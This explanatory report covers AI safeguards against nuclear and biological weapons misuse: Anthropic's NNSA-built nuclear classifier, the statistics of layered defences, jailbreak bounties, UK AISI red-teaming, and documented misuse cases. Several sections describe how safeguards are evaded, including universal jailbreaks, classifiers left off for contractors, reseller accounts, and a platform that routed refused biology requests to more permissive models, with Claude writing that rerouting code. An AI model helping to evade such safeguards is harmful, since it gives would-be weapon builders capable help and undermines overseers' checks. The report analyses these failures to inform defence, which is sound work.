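An expected number of 1.44 undetected attempts corresponds to a 76% chance of at least one, and 0.17 to a 16% chance. Allison and Herzog conclude that investment in detection works well if AI improves at a moderate pace. If AI improves very fast, they think governments would get more from restricting the technology or reducing countries' reasons for wanting a bomb.

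These results are scenarios because the most important inputs are assumptions. Allison and Herzog assumed that the ability to hide a nuclear programme doubles every seven months, a rate they took from tests of AI models. No one has observed such doubling, and a model can improve rapidly at mathematics or programming without making a uranium plant any easier to conceal.

The choice of limits also partly determines the outcome. Evasion can rise to 120 points, while detection reaches 59 on its normal path and 82 with the large investment, so evasion will overtake detection in either case if it grows fast enough. A different limit could reverse the order, and there is no measurement to establish which limit is right.

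The most alarming figure, 1.44 undetected attempts per decade in the fastest scenario, depends on the assumption that governments will start more programmes when they think they can hide them. Without that assumption, the figure is 0.40. At a fixed rate of 0.05 attempts a year, there would be half an attempt per decade on average, and with at least a 10% chance of detection, no more than 0.45 of an attempt could go undetected, however capable AI becomes. It is plausible that governments would start more programmes, but nobody has data on how strongly they would respond.

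Even the starting rate is hard to check. Allison and Herzog compare it with four clandestine efforts uncovered since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Two of these began before 1991, and without them the rate is about 0.06 a year, close to their figure. But the comparison leaves out any programmes that stayed hidden, which are the ones the model is meant to count.

Allison and Herzog describe the index as a way to organize thinking about policy and say that it is "not intended as a predictive tool". Used that way, it is helpful for thinking about timing. Detection systems take years to fund and build, so governments that wait for proof that AI is helping countries hide weapons programmes may act too late.

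### The nuclear classifier

AI companies still have reason to withhold help with weapons, even if the difficulty of getting fissile material is the stronger barrier. To do so, they have to recognize dangerous questions, but the people best able to identify them work with secrets they can't share.

Anthropic approached the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. From April 2024, NNSA specialists tested whether Anthropic's Claude models would provide dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model. In August 2025, the company announced a classifier developed from this work, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up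 to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

The NNSA could not reveal classified information, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. According to Anthropic, after a year of testing, the NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it and use it to build the classifier. Anthropic then generated artificial test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the results matched the right labels, Anthropic improved the classifier, and they repeated the process.

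In preliminary tests, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones. It missed about one in nineteen harmful prompts. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of prompts correctly.

Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. It raised false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some people who were only discussing current affairs. Another system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged some of Anthropic's own testers, who were sending deliberately alarming prompts and did not know it was running. This is encouraging, though such prompts are probably easier to detect than those of someone trying to avoid attention.

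### How much a perfect score can show

If a test produces no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate is probably below some limit that depends on the number of harmless prompts in the test, but it could still be above zero.

Anthropic did not publish the number of harmless prompts, but its percentages allow an estimate. Every error was a missed harmful prompt. These errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% must have been harmful and 27% harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If it was close to 300, about 80 prompts were harmless.

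Under the statistical rule of three, if something never happens in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. This is because a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3/n would make no mistakes on n harmless prompts only about 5% of the time. With 80 prompts, the upper limit is 3/80, or 3.75%.

A rate of 3.75% would produce 37,500 false alarms in a million harmless conversations like those in the test. The true number may be far lower, even close to zero, but 80 prompts are too few to show that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, Anthropic would need to test about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

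The uncertainty matters because real attempts at misuse are rare. Suppose ten harmful conversations are mixed in with the million harmless ones. The classifier would catch nine or ten of them. At the upper limit of 37,500 false alarms, only about one flag in 4,000 would be genuine. If the false-alarm rate were actually one in 10,000, there would be 100 false alarms, and about one flag in twelve would be genuine. Reviewers could easily check the smaller number of flags, but the larger number would make the real cases hard to find unless another automated system sorted the flags first.

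The calculation also assumes that real conversations resemble the test prompts. The false alarms over the Middle East give some reason to doubt this, and Anthropic found real traffic "more complex and surprising" than its artificial examples. Anthropic also used rounds of testing to improve the classifier, so the published figures could somewhat overstate its performance if the final round reused earlier prompts.

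### The dispute over what the classifier protects

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, who has a background in nuclear safety, has a more basic objection. She spoke to WIRED for *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* (Gault, 2025). According to the institute's notice of the article, she considers the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon both a magic trick and security theatre. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier is irrelevant. By the same reasoning, if government testers fail to get dangerous answers from a model, that may show only that it lacked the data.

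Anthropic justifies the classifier largely by what models may become able to do. It argues that as models grow more capable, developers need to keep monitoring whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge, and that private companies can't judge this alone. On that view, it makes sense to build the classifier before models can provide such knowledge.

Khlaaf is right that if a model knows no nuclear secrets, its failure to reveal any is little evidence about its safeguards. But the classifier's test scores don't depend on what Claude knows, because they measure only how well the classifier distinguishes worrying conversations from harmless ones. Her objection therefore weakens the claim that the classifier prevents someone from getting a bomb more than the claim that it recognizes worrying conversations.

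Dangerous information can also come from public sources, as the Pennsylvania physicists' book showed in 1946. Knowing how much a model could work out from them would settle the dispute, but Anthropic's account of the project doesn't give the NNSA's findings on this.

### Why there is no public uplift trial

Researchers have not published a nuclear equivalent of the Active Site trial. Much of the difficulty is choosing a task. Biologists could substitute a harmless virus, but the decisive step in making a nuclear weapon is getting fissile material, which researchers cannot hand out or ask participants to acquire. They could ask for written designs instead, but the results would be weak evidence of whether anyone could build a weapon.

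Only people with access to secret information could reliably grade such designs, and the better designs might themselves count as Restricted Data. Publishing detailed results could reveal which answers were right. The Frontier Model Forum notes that without realistic information about threats, companies struggle to design good tests or decide how much capability is too much. It wants to develop shared tests that don't rely on classified material, but these would probably have to avoid the most sensitive questions.

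Companies have turned to expert judgement instead. For its o1 model, released in 2024, OpenAI recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear subjects to question a version that hadn't been trained to refuse requests. The exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure uplift.

The safety documents that companies published in 2026 tell the public little more. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates its models on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but has no separate rating for nuclear weapons. Anthropic's February card for Claude Opus 4.6 explains the decision to release the model, and discusses nuclear risk there under a joint heading with chemical, biological and radiological risks. The models may still have been tested for nuclear risk, since the NNSA can do so in secret, but outsiders have to take the result on trust.

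The arrangement also depends on good relations between a company and its government. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models without restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with the company. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

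## How do safeguards on hosted models work, and how well do they hold?

The nuclear classifier is one of several safeguards between a hosted model and someone who wants help with a weapon. In biology, where some companies have worked hardest, experts take much longer to get past these safeguards than they used to, but they still can. By December 2025 the British government's testers had found a way past every system they had tested.

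The Frontier Model Forum divides safeguards against biological misuse into five kinds. Developers can limit the biological knowledge in a model, which matters most when they publish its weights. They can train the model to decline dangerous requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, and control who has access. They can also support defences outside the model, such as screening orders for custom DNA. The Forum doesn't recommend a best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new attacks.

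### From the account to the answer

A user first needs an account. The company can turn away people in countries under sanctions, ask for proof of identity, or open a new model to a small group before everyone else. When the Forum wrote its list, identity checks were still experimental or only proposed. They deter customers, raise privacy concerns, and shut out people with good reasons to stay anonymous, and someone with a stolen identity can pass them.

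The next obstacle is the model's own training, in which developers show it examples of requests it should decline and reward it for declining similar ones. This changes the model's behavior but doesn't remove its knowledge, so a jailbreak can still bring that knowledge out. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Risk Report* (February 2026) that widely known jailbreaks defeat the refusals of most current models. It thinks attackers could get sustained help fairly easily if refusals were the only safeguard.

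Refusal rates also differ a good deal between models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology questions and answered 99% of harmless ones, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The best performers refuse more than 90% of the high-risk questions, with help from safeguards outside the model. Companies can refuse more questions without turning away every scientist by applying stricter rules to some users. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes training the model to decline a wider range of dual-use questions from users flagged as potentially high risk, which helps only if the company has flagged the right people.

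Someone who gets the model to cooperate still has to get past the classifiers. These check both the request and the answer, since an innocent-looking request can lead to a dangerous answer. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples, and says that they and its other protections have made its models much less likely to help with weapons. But it writes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses". Classifiers also slow answers down, cost money to run and block some legitimate research.

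Anthropic leaves these classifiers off its weaker models. It decided which models to protect after a 2025 trial of attack planning. Compared with people who had only the internet, those using Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high. Both results were below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but it added the classifiers to Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that they were needed.

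Some customers also use the stronger models without classifiers. In February 2026, one life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic used to exempt entire large organizations, but since November 2025 it has exempted only the individual employees who need it. It also offers a version for US government users with security clearances, which refuses fewer requests, needs no classifiers and, as of February, ran without monitoring by Anthropic. For all these users, most of the protection comes from vetting them beforehand.

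The company can still examine a conversation after it ends. Because no user is waiting for an answer, reviewers can use slower and more powerful programs. They can also look for suspicious patterns across weeks of use, although the Forum warns that this is hard to do without invading privacy or flagging harmless research. In May 2025 Anthropic planned to use such programs to find jailbreaks that had got past its real-time classifiers. By February 2026 it had made this work a lower priority because too few of the results were useful. That may be a sensible use of staff, but it weakens the safeguard best placed to notice someone who makes repeated attempts.

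If a company notices suspicious use, it can close or limit the account. The Forum also lists a proposal to secretly slow suspicious users down or give them worse answers, so that they don't realize they've been caught. A scientist flagged by mistake could then unknowingly act on bad information.

### Why layers fail together

Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of dangerous requests, and a classifier behind it also misses 10%. If the two fail independently, only 1% of dangerous requests succeed (0.1 × 0.1). A third independent layer of the same quality would reduce this to 0.1%, so several mediocre safeguards can do better than a single good one.

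Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the classifier gives the combined failure rate only if their failures are independent. If 10% of harmful requests get past the model and the classifier misses half of those, 5% get through. If it misses all of them, the full 10% get through and the classifier adds no protection. Some overlap is likely, because a request that appears harmless may get past both.

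Layers of safeguards can also fail together when they depend on the same setting. Anthropic disclosed such a case in August 2026, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have let reviewers notice. Outside vendors vetted the people with access, and many of those vendors could not have kept out the kind of attacker the classifiers were meant to stop.

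Vetting, blocking and review were all weak or missing for the same people at the same time, so here they didn't work as three separate layers. Anthropic later had a model search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to attack the model. Staff read the 62 and found no clear misuse, so the gap probably did no harm. Still, Anthropic concluded that other undiscovered gaps were now more likely, and it also raised its February estimate of the risk from its models from "very low" to "low". The blogger thezvi (2026) suggests in *Anthropic Risk Report* that anyone who reports getting past the classifiers may well have found a route where the classifiers weren't running.

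Engineers can also dismiss a weakness because they trust the other safeguards around it. In 2025, US government testers found two flaws in an OpenAI agent, a model that operates a computer for its user. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, OpenAI's engineers at first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers combined the flaws with a known attack and took over another user's agent half the time. Engineers could just as easily make the same mistake with biological safeguards as with computer security.

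### What persistence does to the odds

Repeated attempts can defeat a safeguard that fails only 1% of the time. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that the safeguard blocks all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

Real attempts are not independent. The 63% figure is too high for an attacker who just repeats a failed request, because it will usually fail again, and too low for one who learns from each refusal.

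Bans help by limiting how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure carries a 10% chance of losing the account. Each attempt then has a 9.9% chance of ending in a ban, so the chance of succeeding before being banned is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%, no matter how many times the attacker is willing to try. But an attacker who can get ten accounts, one after another, is back to about 62%. Bans therefore depend on checks that stop the same person from returning, and the trade in stolen and resold access weakens both the bans and the checks.

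Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. If each attempt had a separate 1% chance of producing a useful answer, getting 30 answers would take about 3,000 attempts on average, and a company should notice that many. A universal jailbreak, which works on most questions in a subject, removes this protection because the attacker has to find it only once. Anthropic therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks that leave the model's answers accurate and detailed.

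The company admits it could be wrong about how much help an attacker needs. Someone might get a full plan in one session and carry it out alone. thezvi adds that one good answer could make a large difference to someone stuck on a particular problem. The Active Site trial partly fits both views, since a few hard steps seem to have stopped most novices even with eight weeks of help.

### Finding failures and repairing them

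When somebody reports a failure in a hosted model, the company can fix it for every user at once. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. On average, more than 100 people a month take part in this bounty program, under confidentiality agreements and using special accounts that Anthropic can monitor. They try to get informative answers to eight biology questions that the classifiers would normally block. Anthropic also pays security firms to look for jailbreaks and stolen access keys on criminal marketplaces.

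In 2025 Anthropic predicted that an effective, publicly known jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, an attacker would have had 9 to 18 days of access over a three-month project. The record up to February 2026 was better than predicted, as the company knew of no such jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its improved classifiers in May 2025. But the jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to fix than it had hoped, and it was still working on the latest one. It did not say how long the fixes took.

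Less is known about jailbreaks that people keep secret. Anthropic concedes that if its searchers find nothing on criminal marketplaces, they may have failed to get into the right ones. It thinks a secret sale is unlikely because the seller would have to give up the reward for reporting the jailbreak and find buyers who stay quiet. But the reward attracts fewer reports if someone else will pay more, and Anthropic says it watches for signs of that.

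Fixing one jailbreak may also block others that nobody has reported, because many of the jailbreaks that Anthropic has seen exploit overlapping weaknesses. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to make sure that old failures don't return.

A company can also act quickly once it knows about a problem. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, running without the biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip, after this access had been possible for several weeks.

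### Protecting the weights

None of these layers would protect a stolen copy of the model, so Anthropic tries to make copying the weights slow and easy to detect. Because the files take up several terabytes, limiting how fast data can leave the network gives security staff time to react. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved software. A stolen password alone is of little use because employees log in with physical security keys on approved devices.

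Anthropic claims to be protected against most attackers, with large exceptions. The claim excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, and about ten other groups with similar resources. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", which Anthropic defines as anyone inside the company, whatever their skill, who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

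The August report kept the exception for states. thezvi considers this unacceptable now that Anthropic has an internal model more capable than any it has released.

A state that stole a model might not need it to make a known biological weapon, because it could hire experts. The greater danger to the public is that the copy would spread. Anthropic thinks a stolen model is unlikely to become widely available, partly because the thief would have to share it without Anthropic finding out and shutting it down. This is only modestly reassuring, because a company has little power over copies on private computers abroad.

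### Attacks by the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks companies' models with the companies' cooperation. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. The answers they obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

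Anthropic reports a more reassuring finding. In its limited testing, most jailbreaks of its classifiers made the model's answers worse, sometimes substantially. Both findings can be true because AISI's experts were trying to build a strong attack, while Anthropic was describing all the attempts from its reward scheme and outside testers, including weak ones. AISI's finding matters more because an attacker would choose the strongest jailbreak available.

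The effort needed to break safeguards has risen sharply, at least in one comparison. AISI attacked the biological safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart. The first took an expert 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness, while the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, calls this a roughly 40-fold improvement.

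That figure compares only two systems, so it is a poor guide to the whole industry. It also measures how long an expert took to make the model comply, not whether a novice could have used the answers. Seven hours is not long for someone planning a project that takes months, but AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did. The people who can defeat a good classifier and the people who want a biological weapon are mostly different, which protects the public as long as successful jailbreaks stay private.

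AISI also found that some recent systems were still vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks. A model that took many hours to jailbreak on biology could take much less time on other subjects, partly because companies build some classifiers for one subject only. AISI thinks the difference comes mostly from how much effort a company puts into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

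AISI nevertheless thinks strong safeguards are worth having on the most capable and widely used models. These safeguards delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get, giving governments and others time to prepare.

### The missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra

In late 2026 an outside test found one layer of safeguards almost entirely missing from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October, about three weeks before its public release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the same model with different safeguards. Some had all the safeguards of the public product. Another had its biological classifiers switched off, so that only the model's trained refusals remained. An unreleased version had neither the classifiers nor the trained refusals.

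One SecureBio test checks whether a model will help someone get around the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. With classifiers off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas a comparable version of GPT-6 Astra had refused all of them. GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the dangerous material in the request with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio notes that this substitution reduces the direct risk, but that the help could still be useful with harmful material.

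SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October. On 6 November it received updated versions, including one that refused every request with the classifiers off.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Trained refusals | Biological classifiers | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards (unreleased) | No | Off | 0% |
| Early version | Yes | Off | 2.1% |
| Updated version | Yes | Off | 100% |
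| Three versions with production safeguards | Yes | On | 100% |

The versions with production safeguards refused every request both before and after the repair, so ordinary users would have been blocked on this test. The fault still mattered because the model's own refusals would have been the next barrier if a jailbreak defeated the classifiers or a company switched them off for approved users. The version with no safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, close to GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%, so a failure to refuse could have given users capable help.

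SecureBio found the fault only because it could test the model with the classifiers off. A tester with access only to the production versions would have recorded a perfect score. A good result for one model also can't replace a test of its successor, since these refusals had disappeared within a few months.

The repair got a perfect score on the test that had revealed the problem. That is encouraging, but OpenAI knew by then which behaviour SecureBio had criticized, and the same test can't show whether the repair also covers other kinds of requests.

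### What outside testers can see

The company decides how much outside testers can see. CyberScoop reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance and access to its monitoring models. Anthropic let US and British government testers examine its classifiers, and they found a universal jailbreak so serious that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic concluded that deeper access helps testers find more sophisticated weaknesses.

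thezvi reads the August risk report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels. If so, a period when the reward scheme turns up few or no jailbreaks is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

Yet companies share their models with AISI voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. AISI kept some access, however. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December it had tested GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest hacking exercise.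 But a hacking exercise tests a model's capabilities and doesn't show whether its biological safeguards hold.

Testers also get little time. SecureBio had one week with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It had four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before its preliminary findings, then another week with the updated versions before delivering its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model four days later, which left some time to fix a simple fault but very little to fix one that required a new design.

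Short tests will also become less informative as safeguards improve. If an expert needs seven hours to find a jailbreak, a one-week test is long enough to find one. If safeguards became another 40 times harder to defeat, the same expert would need 280 hours, or seven working weeks. A one-week test would probably find nothing, although a patient attacker could still succeed.

Passing a test doesn't prove that a safeguard is secure, mainly because a failed search shows only that these testers didn't find a weakness in the time they had. Even if a model refuses all 100 requests in a fixed test set, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3%, the upper limit given by the rule of three at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker making 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 95% of the time. The 3% limit also applies only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker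 can send different ones.

The product may also differ from the version that was tested. Anthropic has repeatedly changed its classifiers to strengthen them and reduce their cost, although it generally runs a special round of its reward scheme before a major change. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organization GovAI, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies. Most evaluations focus on the model and omit other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. The report recommends that companies assess each major way of offering a model separately, because the same model can have different safeguards on different platforms.

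The contractor failure supports that recommendation, since no test of the public product could have revealed it. Anthropic was already sending identical test prompts to its models on several cloud platforms to check that each one blocked the same content, but it had not considered the contractors' platforms in its February risk assessment.

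## What biological misuse have AI companies seen?

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. As far as it knew, no private company had published such evidence about its own users before. There is no proof in any of the five cases that anyone wanted a weapon.

The cases appear in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company acted against between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they are not typical of misuse. In every case, the users got around controls that block people in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying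 them could endanger them.

### A platform for scientists in blocked countries

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study changes that could make a virus more harmful. Such research can lead to better vaccines, but it can also produce a more dangerous virus. The application described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The combination of subject and place still worried Anthropic enough to investigate.

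The investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to language models. Many were virologists, with ties to civilian and military institutions. The platform hid where its traffic came from and used a zero-data-retention service, in which the provider doesn't store conversations, so nobody can review them later. The platform's developers were easier to watch than its customers because they did their own work outside that service, through resold access and fake accounts.

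The developers knew that refusals annoyed the scientists, so they built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model. In such a setup, a dangerous request fails only if every model in the chain refuses it. One company's strict safeguards then mostly redirect the user to a competitor's model, and how much this hinders the user depends on how much weaker that model is.

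Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the traffic, and notified the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through services that keep no records.

The developers then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped edit written results from the virus research, which had evidently moved beyond a funding proposal. Editing is minor help compared with designing an experiment, but Claude still contributed to the project after the classifier had blocked the original request.

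### A researcher confined to weaker models

Also in May, Anthropic discovered a researcher outside the United States who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus that might cause a pandemic if altered. The researcher used an anonymous email address and a rented American server, but appeared to belong to a genuine institution. The plans were at a very early stage. Labels in the data suggested the research group had samples of the virus.

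All these conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which belong to Anthropic's weakest class of models, because the classifiers on its stronger models block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly clerical assistance with analysing data and designing studies. This may understate the help, since designing a study is more than clerical work, but Anthropic also judges that neither model could do biology at an expert's level.

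The safeguards therefore deprived this researcher of a good deal of capability, but they didn't end the project. This protection will last only while the models without classifiers stay weak, so if small models keep improving, Anthropic will have to safeguard them too.

### Three projects that got through

In the third case, someone opened an account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. Logins tied the account to a group that Anthropic had already banned. It belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

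One customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for virus research at a state-linked laboratory. Claude supplied everything from the central hypothesis to the statistical plans in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block the work because its stated aim was to make a virus less harmful. The same knowledge could help someone who wanted to preserve or increase the harm.

Reselling also makes suspicious patterns harder to spot over time, because a shared account mixes one scientist's questions with those of a dozen strangers, and the scientist may return later through a different account.

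In the fourth and fifth cases, researchers used Claude for computational work on toxins. The fourth researcher was looking for new medicines in a state-supported programme. Some of the compounds could also have been harmful, and the researcher had cited articles about that danger. The fifth worked for a national research programme and used Claude to write its quarterly progress reports, asking it to keep the identities of the agents vague. That could be a sign of concealment, though scientists have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

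Anthropic banned both researchers' accounts in May 2026, saying they had used Claude from countries where it isn't available. That restriction applies whatever the research is about. Anthropic says it banned the users in all five cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. The first case is the only one for which it explains what initially drew its attention, so it is hard to judge how many similar projects it would miss.

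Anthropic's classifier largely did not impede the work on toxins because it was built to keep novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. These users were trained scientists studying new compounds that might become medicines or poisons. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot block harmful work while allowing beneficial work when both involve the same technical questions and the user's intent is hidden. The company wants to offer the capabilities used in such work only through trusted access.

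None of the five cases involved Anthropic's newer models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which have broader restrictions on biology. The restrictions may have kept these users away. But the newer models had also been available for less time, and Anthropic had never released some of them to the public, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that the restrictions work.

### How common is it?

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

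The search gives a rough idea of how much science these institutions do with Claude, but it can't show how common biological misuse is. Anthropic didn't say how many of the 35 were worrying. It also looked at particular institutions, so it would not have found a terrorist group or a lone individual with no connection to them.

Some news coverage made the findings sound more alarming. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, by McPhillips for CNN, described all 35 efforts as involving potentially concerning activity. It also quoted Anthropic's remark that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, which comes from the report's discussion of computer hacking. The biological cases suggest the opposite, since the users already had scientific training and several had institutional backing.

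The word "blocked" can mislead too. It appears in CNN's headline and in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Anthropic banned the accounts, but in four of the five cases Claude had already helped with the research, and in the fifth it helped after the first bans.

Anthropic takes the five cases as evidence that state-linked researchers do significant dual-use work, want American models for it and routinely evade the controls. It says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological threat close. They support the narrower claim about researchers fairly well, at least if Anthropic's account of them is accurate.

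The company also argues that an innocent-looking request is weak evidence of an innocent purpose. Someone who openly asks for a weapon is probably not very sophisticated, and a capable programme would make its requests look like ordinary science. Some of its researchers might not know the real purpose. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

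The history is a good reason not to rely only on what users say about their work. But if harmless-looking research might always be a cover, a scientist can't dispel suspicion by showing that the research looks harmless. Investigators need other evidence, such as where the work happens or who pays for it. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because military institutes also develop vaccines and governments fund most kinds of science.

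### The ChatGPT users

A Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026 found that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons, according to Pearl (2026) in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons.

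Accounts of the investigation differ on when the requests were made. Pearl dates them to the summer of 2025, while The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that they have continued since then. The figure covers only people whose requests were discovered, so the number who asked could be higher.

ChatGPT answered some of them in detail. Employees thought a high school biology student could follow some of the instructions. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to people familiar with the matter.

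Making a weapon takes much more than an accurate answer, and few novices in the Active Site trial finished the core laboratory tasks even with leading models. This may be less true of poisons, since some require much less skill than growing a virus, and a single figure of "hundreds" that combines the two is hard to interpret. It is also unclear from the published accounts how much of the information the users could have found without ChatGPT. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models.

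The users' motives are also unclear. According to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026), similar requests have reached other companies' chatbots, and nobody knows whether the users had malicious intentions or were testing the systems. Tests can produce equally alarming conversations. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes transcripts that scientists gave to The New York Times. One of them, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, had been testing a chatbot for an AI company before its release. Such transcripts show what a model will answer but aren't evidence of malicious use.

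OpenAI banned the users and did not notify the authorities. US law did not require it to report them. OpenAI told the Journal that it refers such requests to law enforcement when it considers them a credible, real-world danger. It also said that its models are designed to refuse harmful requests, that it tests them before release, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

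A ban stops further questions, but the user keeps any answers already given. If the company tells no one, the user can also start again with another company that has no reason to be suspicious. If companies told the police about everyone who asks about poison, however, they would report many novelists, students and worried parents. A threshold based on credible danger is sensible in principle, but the company applies it alone, usually with only the conversation and the account details to go on.

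The investigation also raised questions about how OpenAI rated the risk of its own model. According to The Decoder, the company internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often because refusals could block health researchers.

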